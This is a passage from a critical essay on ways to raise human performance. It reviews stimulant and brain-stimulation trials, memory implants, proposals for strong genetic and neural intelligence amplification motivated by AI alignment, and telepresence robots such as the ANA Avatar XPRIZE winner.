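Stimulants seem to improve attention indirectly, by making people more awake and making a task feel more worth doing, rather than directly, as people usually assume. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, compared brain scans of 337 American children who had taken a stimulant that morning with scans of several thousand who had not. They measured how closely activity in different brain areas rose and fell together. The groups differed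 in areas linked to wakefulness and reward, but not significantly in the attention networks. The pattern in children who had taken a stimulant resembled that of children who slept longer. Five healthy adults showed the same main changes after taking 40 milligrams of methylphenidate.

Mental performance often follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as dopamine and noradrenaline increase in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that supports planning and working memory. Too little leaves a person drowsy or distractible, and too much disrupts both functions. In a simple model, performance drops with the square of the distance from the best level. A dose that raises the level by *d* then helps only people who started more than *d*/2 below it. Anyone closer overshoots and does worse, so a larger dose helps fewer people.

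Kay and colleagues cite experiments that fit this curve. Low performers improved most on stimulants, while high performers did not change or got worse, and some of them wrongly believed they had improved. If people with very high IQs tend to be near the peak already, most of the extra people above 145 drop out of the supporters' calculation. However, researchers seldom measure a participant's starting level directly, so they can fit an inverted U to almost any result afterwards.

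### What one dose adds

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of healthy, rested adults, mostly in their twenties. Each study compared a single dose with a placebo on laboratory tests of memory, attention or self-control.

| Drug | Studies | Average effect (SD) | 95% interval | Where it helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
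| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating working memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| Amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | Nothing reliable |

Modafinil's average effect was below 0.2, the threshold Roberts and colleagues had set for an effect large enough to matter. Its one success, in updating working memory, is uncertain because the team tested eight mental functions, and a useless drug would have about a one in three chance of passing at least one such test by luck. The result also depended on individual studies. Methylphenidate did better, particularly on recall and sustained attention.

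Amphetamine had the same average effect as methylphenidate, but its studies disagreed so much that the true effect could be anything from slight harm to an improvement of nearly half a standard deviation. Roberts and colleagues concluded that amphetamine produces no improvement and that researchers could probably stop studying it, but their data don't support so firm a conclusion.

The averages may well be too high. A statistical check found no clear sign of missing studies, but the team could not get usable figures for 22 published papers, many of which had found no effect. An earlier meta-analysis, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva et al., 2015), pooled 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate with 1,409 participants. It found a modest overall benefit, but did detect publication bias in the results for working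 memory and long-term memory. Ilieva's team suspected that healthy users might want the energy and motivation more than any improvement in thinking.

If the modafinil figure is right, a gain of 0.12 SD would move someone from the exact middle of the test scores to above about 55 per cent of people. In a group of 100, they would overtake roughly five others.

The 0.12 refers to the spread of scores on separate laboratory tasks, whereas an IQ combines many tests, so it can't be converted to IQ points by multiplying it by 15, the standard deviation of IQ. On an IQ test with ten subtests that correlate with one another at 0.5 on average, a drug that raised the score on every subtest by 0.12 SD would add about 2.4 IQ points rather than 1.8, because people's totals vary less than they would if the subtests were perfectly correlated. A drug that raised only one subtest by that much would add about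 a quarter of a point. Modafinil looks closer to the second case, since its average effects on switching between tasks and on selective attention were almost exactly zero.

Even a gain on every subtest might come from people being more awake. Researchers care about IQ because it reflects a fairly stable ability that predicts how people do at school and work years later. A score that is higher only until the evening doesn't predict the same long-term results.

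### Chess, packing problems and an exam

Laboratory tests measure separate mental skills, while real tasks combine them. Franke and colleagues tested three drugs on one such task in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017). On four separate days, 39 male chess players each took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo without knowing which. Each day, they played twenty 15-minute games against a chess program that the researchers had adjusted to each player's strength.

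Over all 3,059 games, the drugs made no difference to the results. The players thought for longer on all three drugs and lost more games by running out of time. When the researchers left out the games lost on time, the players scored better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo. According to the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology's press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), the gain was about 0.05 points a game, similar to having the white pieces every time. That is worth about 35 chess rating points.

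Supporters like this trial because tournament players are not obviously impaired, so the result seems to contradict the inverted U. But the analysis that found the gain is flawed because it left out games lost on time. The drugs caused some of those losses, so leaving them out removed different kinds of game from the drug days and the placebo days. If a player on modafinil ran out of time mainly in difficult positions, dropping those games would make his remaining results look better even if he played no better. The researchers interpreted the result cautiously. In a passage quoted in Inverse's *Even Chess Leagues Have to Deal With Performance-Enhancing Drugs*, they wrote that the drugs "do not enhance the quality of thinking and decision-making per time unit" but make players more able or willing to keep calculating. Klaus Lieb, who led the trial, said in Mainz University Medical Center's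 *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess* that other researchers needed to replicate it before anyone could be sure.

If stimulants make people think for longer, it matters how much the extra thinking helps. Bowman and colleagues examined this with the knapsack problem, in which participants see items with different weights and values and have to choose the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10, one item weighs 6 and is worth 9, and two others each weigh 5 and are worth 7. The obvious method is to start with the item that has the most value per unit of weight. That is the first item, which leaves no room for either of the others, so the total is 9. The best answer is to take the other two, for a total of 14. Each added item doubles the number of possible combinations, so when there are many items, choosing at random is unlikely to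 find the best set.

Forty adults aged 18 to 35 worked on eight of these problems in each of four sessions, after taking methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. They found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt and moved items in or out six more times. Dextroamphetamine had a similar effect, while the increases on modafinil were too small to be sure of. Despite the extra work, the participants' final knapsacks were slightly less valuable on the drugs than on placebo, and each move added less value.

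Their first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were choosing less systematically. People who had made better moves than average on placebo tended to make worse moves than average on each of the drugs. Luck alone would bring the best placebo performers back towards the average but not below it, so the reversal looks real. Bowman and colleagues also gave the participants standard cognitive tests, and the drugs' effects on those tests did not predict their effects on the knapsack problem, which is a reason not to read much into the laboratory averages.

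In both the chess and knapsack experiments, stimulants made people persist. Persistence is more useful in chess, where calculating another line teaches the player at least something about the position, than in the knapsack task, where swapping items at random mostly wastes time. Neither experiment closely resembles an ordinary job, in which people also choose what to work on and when to stop.

Students have the most obvious practical use for these drugs. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 students a mock exam. The students studied four short texts for 35 minutes and answered 60 questions the next day. One group took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of ten, and the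 differences were not statistically significant.

The paper's title claims too much. A trial with about 25 students per group can reliably detect only a difference of around 0.8 SD or more, far larger than anything in the table above. The students who took the drug before the exam scored about 0.4 SD higher than the placebo group. That could easily be chance, and the paper's own Bayesian analysis favoured no effect, but a gain of around 0.2 SD remains quite possible. Detecting a gain that small would take nearly 400 students per group.

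### Current through the scalp

People who don't want to take a drug can buy devices that pass electricity through the head. In transcranial direct current stimulation, a battery drives one or two milliamps between two damp electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it slightly shifts the voltage across their membranes, making them a little more or less likely to fire in response to their normal inputs. The hope is that practising a task during stimulation will strengthen the circuits the task uses.

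Most of the current does not reach the brain. In experiments on human cadavers, Vöröslakos and colleagues (2018) found that the skin, soft tissue and skull diverted about three quarters of it. The rest spreads over several centimetres, which makes it difficult to target one function without affecting others.

Early studies of electrical brain stimulation reported improvements in memory, arithmetic and language, often in a few dozen students. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled the results of single sessions in healthy adults, using only measures that more than one research group had tried. None of their 59 comparisons showed a significant effect. Defenders replied that many of these comparisons combined just two or three small studies with different electrode positions, so they could have missed a real effect. That is a fair objection, but having so few studies to combine also means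 that the positive findings had rarely been repeated. Researchers can vary the electrode position, the strength and timing of the current, and the test, and with so many combinations some will appear to work by chance.

The more promising results come from alternating current, which researchers tune to the brain's own rhythms. In a study with 150 participants aged 65 to 88, Grover and colleagues (2022) applied it for 20 minutes a day on four consecutive days. Memory for word lists improved, and the improvement lasted at least a month, much longer than the effect of any stimulant. But memory usually declines by that age, so the treatment may have restored an ability that a 30-year-old still has.

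### Implants that respond to a lapse

Electrodes inside the skull avoid the problem of aiming stimulation from outside the head. Surgeons implant them for a week or more in some people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures begin. Many of these patients agree to take part in memory experiments while in hospital. Doctors choose where the electrodes go for medical reasons, so a researcher who wants to stimulate a particular area may find only a few suitable patients.

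The early results were discouraging. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists several such experiments in which stimulating the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for forming new memories, made memory worse. In *Electrical Stimulation Modulates High γ Activity and Human Memory Performance*, Kucewicz and colleagues (2018) stimulated one of four brain areas in each of 22 patients who were learning lists of 12 words. Memory improved only with stimulation of the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain. According to the review *Neuroprosthetics*, two of the four patients stimulated there improved individually.

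Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, added a way to choose when to stimulate. They first recorded each patient's brain activity while the patient studied words, and trained a classifier to identify the patterns that preceded forgetting. When the patient studied new lists, the equipment stimulated the lateral temporal cortex only if the classifier predicted that the patient would forget the current word. The 25 patients recalled about 15 per cent more words, which is a little over half a word per list for someone who normally remembers four.

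This work was part of a programme aimed at treating veterans with brain injuries. The timing of stimulation is crucial. A summary in *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* reports that stimulation reduced recall when memory was already working well, which looks much like the inverted U for stimulants. In a follow-up with 47 patients, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects*, memory improved only when the electrodes were near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. A March 2026 analysis, *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, again found better recall when a predicted memory lapse triggered the stimulation.

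Robert Hampson and colleagues at Wake Forest took a more ambitious approach in 2018. They modelled how signals passed between two parts of each patient's hippocampus when a memory formed successfully, then stimulated the hippocampus with the pattern the model predicted. In eight patients, they reported improvements of 35 to 37 per cent on tests of visual memory. In a later experiment from the same programme, with 14 patients, stimulation clearly changed memory in only about a fifth of cases. Most of these changes were improvements, but some were for the worse.

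These effects are real, and the closed-loop result has held up better than most findings about electrical stimulation through the scalp. But they are small improvements in remembering lists and pictures, seen in people with epilepsy, which often damages memory. Nobody has shown that a healthy brain would benefit, and a healthy person would need surgery to better remember the kind of information a phone can already store.

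### Restoring tired minds

The most common criticism of stimulants and brain stimulation is that they mostly bring tired or impaired people back to normal. The evidence for stimulants is strongest in such people. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (2025), 11 military student pilots stayed awake for 24 hours twice, once on modafinil and once on a placebo. At two and four in the morning, they were less sleepy and reacted faster on modafinil. Some benefited much more than others, and these differences were consistent. Caffeine may work nearly as well. In *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, reaction times worsened less overnight on either drug than on a placebo.

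Kay and colleagues found the same division among the American children they studied. Children with ADHD did better at school and on cognitive tests if they took a stimulant, and children who slept too little got better grades if they took one. Well-rested children without ADHD gained nothing except slightly faster reactions. The study did not assign the drugs at random, so other differences between the families could explain part of these results.

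The best reply is that most people do much of their work while tired. A surgeon at the end of a long shift performs well below her rested level, and restoring her to that level is a large practical gain even if her best performance doesn't improve. Alertness also matters for staying employed alongside machines. A person who supervises several robots overnight and steps in when one fails needs to stay alert through hours of boredom, which stimulants help with. The supporters' calculation about millions of workers doesn't depend on anyone becoming cleverer than they already are on a good day.

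I find this reply persuasive for particular shifts but weaker as a plan for a whole workforce. Almost all the trials measured a single dose. Someone who takes modafinil every day may sleep worse and start the next morning tired, and nobody has shown that a year of regular use raises a healthy worker's output. *Sleep deprivation*, a 2026 review, warns that repeated doses may not prevent decline during long periods without sleep and can make people overconfident. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a 2015 comparison of enhancement methods, concluded that drugs were no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

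The reply also helps with only one sense of relevance, keeping a job. With modafinil, the bridge engineer who signs designs she no longer understands could stay awake to sign more of them, and might stay employed for longer. But the drug won't help her follow calculations that she can't follow when well rested.

### What a stronger drug would have to change

Stimulants change how strongly existing brain circuits respond. Adding a second stimulant is mostly like raising the dose of the first, which eventually worsens performance, so small gains from similar drugs don't add up to a large one. Evolution has also had a long time to produce any improvement as simple as slightly more dopamine.

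A drug that raised the general ability of rested, healthy adults by a whole SD would probably have to change the brain's circuits. It might make connections between neurons strengthen faster during learning, or let the adult brain form new ones as readily as a child's does. Such a drug might do nothing noticeable on the first day. The user would have to study for months while taking it, and would keep what they had learned after stopping. One faint hint that this is possible comes from Gervain and colleagues (2013), who gave a small group of men valproate, an epilepsy drug that affects how cells switch genes on and off. These men learned to identify musical notes by ear better than men on a placebo. Adults hardly ever learn to do this, but it is a single narrow skill.

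The dangers would also be greater. A brain that rewires easily can lose what it has learned, and new connections in the wrong places can cause seizures. To know whether such a drug worked, researchers would have to test high-scoring, well-rested people on several kinds of unfamiliar reasoning problems weeks after the last dose, and no existing drug has passed such a test.

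## The case for much larger biological gains in intelligence

Advocates of strong amplification want to produce people who can solve problems that nobody alive can solve. They would consider a drug too weak even if it raised healthy adults' reasoning by a standard deviation. Two of the main advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who publishes as TsviBT and works on ways to amplify human intelligence.

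### A problem beyond today's researchers

The problem they most want solved is alignment, which means making an AI system far cleverer than people pursue aims that people would endorse. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out their reasoning in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe that alignment is solvable in principle, but that researchers are nowhere near a solution and couldn't reliably recognise one. They compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners thought they were close to turning lead into gold. Alchemists could fail and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a failed attempt to align a superhuman AI would kill everyone, so the first attempt has to work.

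They don't expect AI to do the work either, because an AI clever enough to solve a problem that defeats the best researchers would already be dangerous, and those researchers couldn't check its answer. Smarter humans come "pre-aligned", with much the same emotions and social motives as everyone else. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice whenever they were rationalising, and so stop expecting unworkable ideas to succeed. In a remark quoted in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, Yudkowsky guessed that ordinary researchers would still pick "a plausible-sounding non-solution" even with a hundred years to work.

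Yudkowsky and Soares's plan depends on governments first shutting down the development of frontier AI. Enhanced researchers would then need years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan's prospects very uncertain, and in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal for biotechnologists to get in touch, they say they are not experts in the biology.

TsviBT (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (short for human intelligence amplification and existential risk), reaches the same conclusion, partly because he trusts Yudkowsky's judgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. He also applies Nick Bostrom's reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making humanity less intelligent would make AI safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. He adds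 that good results usually take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, whereas a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He also thinks that a world with millions of geniuses already curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AI.

TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) dismisses the smaller gains from drugs, better sleep and ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce". Supporters of stimulants instead add up tiny improvements across a million workers, which makes sense for work that people can divide among themselves. TsviBT is thinking of problems that need an idea no member of the group is able to have. Nobody has shown that alignment is such a problem. If progress on it comes mainly from many people running experiments and catching one another's mistakes, a modest gain for all of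 them could be worth more than a few geniuses.

### How rare seven standard deviations is

TsviBT's goal is to create many people who are seven standard deviations (SDs) above average, an IQ of 205. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion is six SDs above average, or roughly eight people now alive. Seven SDs is about one in 800 billion, which he rounds to a trillion. About 100 billion people have ever been born, so if IQ follows the bell curve, probably none of them reached that level.

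These rarities follow from the curve, but TsviBT chose seven based on his own judgement of how difficult the problem is. He doesn't aim higher because larger changes to the brain carry more risk. No existing test could confirm that someone had reached the target, since publishers calibrate IQ scales on a few thousand people and have nobody to compare such a person with.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), TsviBT describes strong amplification more modestly, as a gain of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points. An average person who gained 50 points would reach 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 already exceeds, and people at that level have not solved alignment. To reach 205 with the same gain, someone would have to start at 155, a level that only about one person in 8,000 exceeds. A 50-point method would therefore produce the people he wants only if it were applied to people, or parents, who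 were already exceptional.

### Algernon's law

Anyone who proposes a way to improve the brain has to explain why evolution didn't do it first. This constraint is usually called Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last. If intelligence helped our ancestors survive and raise children, a mutation that made people smarter without any drawback would have spread through the population long ago. So if evolution could have made such a change and didn't, the change probably reduces the number of surviving descendants in some other way.

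TsviBT's overview lists several ways round the law:

- Some costs no longer matter. The brain uses about 400 kilocalories a day, so one that used a quarter more would need roughly an extra slice of bread. That could have been serious in a famine but is trivial for most people now.
- Engineers have materials that evolution never had, such as metal wire, radio and electric power.
- People may want something different from what evolution favours, and accept having fewer children in return for greater intelligence.
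- Evolution removes harmful mutations slowly, while new ones keep appearing. Deliberate selection could be much stronger.

Some of his readers add that the law assumes evolution had finished improving human intelligence. Our species is only about 300,000 years old and may not have had time to get much smarter. The law is best taken as a reason to ask what each proposal does that evolution couldn't or wouldn't do. That question usually has no good answer for stimulants, but it does for artificial wiring.

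### Wiring a brain to itself

About half of the human brain is white matter, compared with about a tenth in rodents. White matter contains long fibres (axons) with fatty sheaths that speed up their signals. In *Prosthetic connectivity*, TsviBT (2022) infers that evolution strongly favoured more long-range connections but ran out of room for them. Fast axons are thick, and metal wires could carry the same signals in less space.

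He proposes putting recording electrodes in one area of the brain and stimulating electrodes in another. When a neuron beside a recording electrode fires, a wire or radio link carries the signal to a stimulating electrode, which excites the neurons around it. No computer has to interpret the signal. He hopes the neurons will learn to use the new connections as they learn to use natural ones. Surgeons would switch on a few connections at a time so that the brain could adapt and problems would show up while they were small. TsviBT describes all of this as "pure speculation".

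The white matter figures support his argument less than they seem to. A bigger brain needs longer fibres just to connect its parts. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000) found that across 59 species of mammal, white matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger. Much of the difference between people and rodents may therefore be due to brain size, which makes it weak evidence about what limits intelligence.

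In an overview, TsviBT estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million. The estimate for current implants is safe, since Neuralink's has 1,024 electrodes and each connection would need one at either end. The million figure is a guess. The bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain contains over 200 million axons, so a million artificial connections would add only about 0.5 per cent. TsviBT thinks tens of thousands might be enough if they joined areas that currently have almost no direct link. For example, if signals from the prefrontal cortex went to the visual cortex, which is very good at finding patterns, the person might learn to perceive patterns in their own thinking.

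One commenter, who had studied enhancement for several years before moving to alignment research, argued that existing implants have enough channels. He cited Rosen and Halgren (2022), who estimated that only about 6,200 axons connect a typical pair of areas in the same hemisphere. He reasoned that six implants with a few thousand electrodes each could match the brain's own long-range links. TsviBT asked how connections could be so sparse when half the brain is white matter, and the commenter replied that the fibres are thick and so take up a lot of space.

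Counting pairs of brain areas also reconciles the two figures. An atlas that divides each hemisphere into 180 areas has about 16,000 pairs per hemisphere. At 6,200 axons a pair, that comes to around 100 million axons. The commenter may be right that one new link between two areas needs only thousands of channels. But evolution has already produced thousands of such links, and neither man has evidence that one more would make a person noticeably cleverer.

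Damage is a more definite obstacle. TsviBT uses the term "butcher number" for the number of neurons an electrode kills for each one it records, and says that current electrodes kill more than they record. He suggests that losing 0.1 per cent of the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons might be too much. A million connections would reach that limit if each one killed 16 neurons. Electrodes also can't reproduce the chemical signals that a receiving neuron sends back to the neuron that excited it, and the brain may need that feedback to learn.

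### Linking brains and adding tissue

The same equipment could connect two people's brains. TsviBT imagines many thousands of electrodes in several areas of each brain, letting the two people exchange signals faster than speech and without having to find words. He guesses that this would take about a hundredth as many connections as rewiring a single brain, and thinks that alone makes it worth trying. He isn't confident that it would make either person much better at hard philosophical problems.

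So far, researchers have sent only single decisions between people. In a 2019 experiment at the University of Washington, Jiang, Rao and colleagues used scalp electrodes to read yes-or-no decisions from two people playing a game like Tetris. Magnetic pulses delivered the answers as flashes of light to a third player, who couldn't see where the block would land. The groups made the right move about 81 per cent of the time, but the players had agreed in advance what a flash meant. Two brains have no shared code for half-formed thoughts, and would have to develop one before a faster link would help.

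Another approach is to grow extra brain tissue. Electrodes could connect a person to neurons in a dish, or surgeons could transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons (only about 0.6 per cent of the number in the cortex) into the head. There is some evidence that transplanted neurons can become part of the host brain's circuits. Revah and colleagues (2022) transplanted clusters of human neurons into newborn rats, and some of the human cells responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. But this may work less well in adults, whose brains have mostly finished forming the connections that a newborn's brain is still making.

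The same commenter thought transplants would be even harder than TsviBT supposed. People who regrow some connections after a brain injury sometimes get worse as a result, and he considers badly connected neurons a bigger problem than too few. TsviBT largely agrees, and his overview had already noted that the arrangement of neurons might matter and would be hard to copy, and that thinking might depend more on long-range communication than on the number of cells. Donor tissue would be better organised, but TsviBT calls that option more gruesome. When the commenter proposed using the brains of living pigs, bred to have more human-like neurons, TsviBT objected that it seemed immoral and would never serve more than a few people.

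### Why he doubts brain-to-computer links

TsviBT suggests connecting brains to other brains, even though computers are much easier to make, because nobody knows what the computer should do. Engineers can train a speech decoder because they know which sentence the person was trying to say, but nobody can supply the right answer for a signal meant to help someone have a new philosophical idea. Neurons from another brain at least come from a process that has already produced thought.

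Some uses of an implant aren't worth an operation. TsviBT points out that an implant could give someone a compass sense or infrared vision, but that glasses could do nearly as well. He is more interested in data that the eyes handle badly, such as the internal state of a large neural network, which would look like static on a screen.

*research direction be the agi you want to see in the world* suggests a way around this difficulty. The proposal, from people who say they are not neuroscientists, is to connect electrodes to an artificial neural network and train it to predict brain activity and write activity back. The network would learn its task from the brain, so nobody would have to specify it. But a network that perfectly predicts what some neurons are about to do adds nothing the person didn't already have. It would have to go on to do something better, which again raises the question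 of what counts as better.

The commenter has proposed a similar scheme, with small AI models standing in for extra columns of cortex. He rightly points out that surgeons have put implants in areas that control movement or the senses, so the modest results so far don't show what an implant elsewhere could do. But he also guesses that multiplying a person's effective brain volume by ten would add at least seven SDs within a month or so, because he overestimates how much small differences in volume affect ability. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) pooled 88 studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so a person whose brain is one SD larger than average would score less than four IQ points higher.

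### Changing genes instead

TsviBT expects genetic methods to work best. One option is to edit the brain cells of adults. An advantage is that exceptional adults could volunteer. But the editing tools are hard to get into the brain and can damage DNA, many of the relevant genes act in childhood, and some cells would never receive the edits. His "optimistic ceiling" for the gain is two to three SDs, or 30 to 45 IQ points, but this is another guess. One sceptical reader thought only 1 to 20 per cent of these genes' benefit would remain once the brain had developed.

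TsviBT prefers reprogenetics, which *New cause area*, his March 2026 appeal for support, defines as technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. It relies on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. His calculation starts from a published score that explains over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ. The correlation between the score and IQ is the square root of that share. He rounds the share down to one ninth, which gives a correlation of one third, so each SD of score predicts a third of an SD of IQ:

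10 SDs of score × 1/3 = 3.33 SDs of IQ

3.33 × 15 points = 50 points

Ten SDs is far more than parents can obtain today. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by only about 1.1 SDs, because siblings differ less than strangers do. By the same arithmetic, that is a gain of five or six IQ points.

To get to ten, a laboratory could repeat the selection many times in a dish. It would make cells go through meiosis, the division that shuffles genes when the body makes eggs and sperm, then keep the cells with the best scores, combine them and start again. TsviBT estimates that this would cost "very roughly" $100,000 and take a few months per genome, if someone first works out how to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing. He considers the main bottleneck to be giving the resulting cell the chemical marks on DNA that a healthy embryo needs. These marks control which genes are active,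 and nobody fully understands how to set them correctly in a cultured cell.

The calculation also assumes that the genes counted in the score cause higher IQ. Parents who pass on genes that raise the score may also provide more books and better schools, so the score may overstate the genes' effect. If half of the correlation came from upbringing, the gain would be 25 points instead of 50. TsviBT replies that researchers have checked IQ scores of this kind by comparing siblings, who share an upbringing. He adds that predictions follow a straight line up to about two SDs from the average.

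Chance would produce a score ten SDs above the mean about once in 10^23 people. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* extended this reasoning to claim that existing human variation could produce a person with a predicted IQ of around 1,700, though an IQ that high has no clear meaning.

A genome ten SDs above average differs less from an average one than its rarity suggests, as an analogy with coins illustrates. Tossing 10,000 coins gives about 5,000 heads, with an SD of 50. Ten SDs above that is 5,500 heads, which would almost never happen by luck but requires turning over only 500 tails. All heads would be 100 SDs above average, which is roughly where the 1,700 comes from. Unlike coins, though, genes can affect one another.

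Farm animals are the best evidence on this point. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 strain on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. Decades of selection had moved body weight far outside its original range, as TsviBT would expect. The modern birds are also prone to lameness and heart failure. A farmer finds out about such problems within weeks, but parents would wait about twenty years to see how a child turned out. TsviBT accepts that pushing any score too far is dangerous, and would stop well short of what is arithmetically possible.

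### Cleverer but not wiser

The most serious objection is that strong amplification might work and make things worse. TsviBT collected the arguments for this view in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He doesn't believe all of them, but says that some give him real pause. IQ is the easiest mental ability to measure and so the easiest to raise, and wisdom might not rise with it. He compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Enhanced people might also be harder for the rest of society to understand, persuade or restrain. This replies directly to the reversal test, because our laws and customs have adapted to the present level of intelligence, which could therefore be the best one.

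Extra intelligence might also help AI capabilities research more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers can run experiments, see what works and divide the labour, while alignment researchers get much less feedback and have to do more of their work in sequence. One commenter added that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. TsviBT called this a good question and tentatively answered that other traits, and the surroundings in which enhanced children grow up, also matter a great deal.

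His general reply, in part 1, is that wisdom and good judgement are difficult mental tasks, which cleverer people should do better. He also expects cleverer AI researchers to see the danger sooner and stop. The first claim is plausible up to a point, but the second is doubtful, because some very able people understand the warnings and build AI anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares would raise intelligence slowly, starting with visibly altruistic people in a well-designed institution, though they accept that people may reasonably worry about a power grab. TsviBT assumes that anyone could use the technology, because restricting it would be unfair and probably impossible. He therefore can't rely on choosing good people, and some of the geniuses his methods produced would go to work for AI companies.

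## The case for telepresence

Supporters of telepresence argue that ordinary people, without any boost to their intelligence, already have the judgement and dexterity that robots most lack, and that a good enough remote link would let them use those skills anywhere. Robots have strong arms, accurate motors and sharp cameras, but they are much less reliable at deciding what to do with an unfamiliar object or sensing how hard to grip it. If an operator supplies those skills, a robot can do useful work before anyone solves these problems in software.

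### Manual work without travel

In 1980 Minsky began his case for telepresence with work in dangerous places. A year after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, technicians were still waiting to inspect the damaged reactor, where a few minutes' work would expose them to a year's permitted dose of radiation. He expected the repairs and lost energy to cost $1 billion, and thought good remotely controlled hands might have cut this to a few million. He made the same argument for mining coal seams too thin for a miner to enter, and for construction on the sea floor and the Moon.

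Richard Baldwin, a trade economist, starts from the difference in wages between countries. Most low-paid workers can't move to richer countries because voters there resist mass migration. In HuffPost's *Forget A.I. 'Remote Intelligence' Will Be Much More Disruptive*, he predicted that a worker in Peru would soon be able to clean a hotel room in Manhattan without leaving home. In an interview republished in ISPR's *Economist: Telepresence and telerobotics are driving latest phase of globalization* (2016), he imagined people in Kenya or Buenos Aires cleaning London hotel rooms for a tenth of the local cost. His better-known term, "telemigration", means living in one country and working in an office in another (Baldwin, 2019), which is easier because it takes little more than a computer.

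Telepresence robots have to be faster and cheaper to be useful in hotels than in reactors. A power company would accept a slow, expensive robot in a reactor because nobody can safely work there. A hotel already employs cleaners who can make a bed in a few minutes, so a remote worker has to come close to their speed, and the savings in wages have to cover the cost of the robot.

### From the robot's camera to the operator's hand

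The ANA Avatar XPRIZE was a $10 million telepresence competition that ended in 2022. NimbRo, a University of Bonn team, built the winning system, which Behnke, Adams and Locke (2023) describe in *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems*.

The robot has two cameras set as far apart as human eyes. They take 46 pictures a second, and a graphics chip compresses the video to 14 million bits a second. Without compression, one camera's video would need nearly 6 billion bits a second, far too much for an ordinary wireless link. Another chip decompresses the video at the operator's end, and a headset shows each eye a slightly different picture, which gives a sense of depth.

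When the operator leans to look around an object, a jointed arm that serves as the robot's neck makes the same movement. The neck and the video both take time to catch up, and a picture that lagged behind every turn of the head would soon make the operator feel sick. The headset therefore redraws the latest picture to match the direction the operator is facing, without waiting for the robot.

The operator's hands are strapped to two robot arms of the same model as the distant robot's. These arms measure where the hands go, while frames on the fingers measure how far they bend. Software then has to work out how the distant robot should move its joints. The position and orientation of a hand take six numbers to describe, but each of the robot's arms has seven joints. For small movements, the two are related by

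δx = J δq

where δx is the change in the hand's position and orientation, δq is the change in the joint angles, and J is a table of how far each joint moves the hand in the arm's current posture. The software knows δx and solves for δq. Because there are seven unknowns and only six equations, many answers put the hand in the right place. People have the same freedom, and can swing an elbow while keeping their hand still. The software chooses an answer that keeps the joints away from their limits.

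The robot can scale its operator's movements up or down instead of copying them exactly. Minsky describes an engineer, Steve Moulton, who put a camera on a roof in Philadelphia and linked it to a helmet. When Moulton made a 30-degree turn of the head move the camera 60 degrees, the wearer felt as if they had a rubber neck. Surgical robots do the opposite, turning a large hand movement into a small one.

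The operator of NimbRo's robot can feel some of what it touches. Sensors in the robot's wrists measure the load on each hand, and motors push on the operator's hands to match. When the robot's fingers close on an object, brakes stop the operator's fingers from closing further but can't push them open. A microphone in one of the robot's fingertips picks up the sound of scraping, and a small device vibrates the operator's finger to convey texture.

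### Why late forces cause shaking

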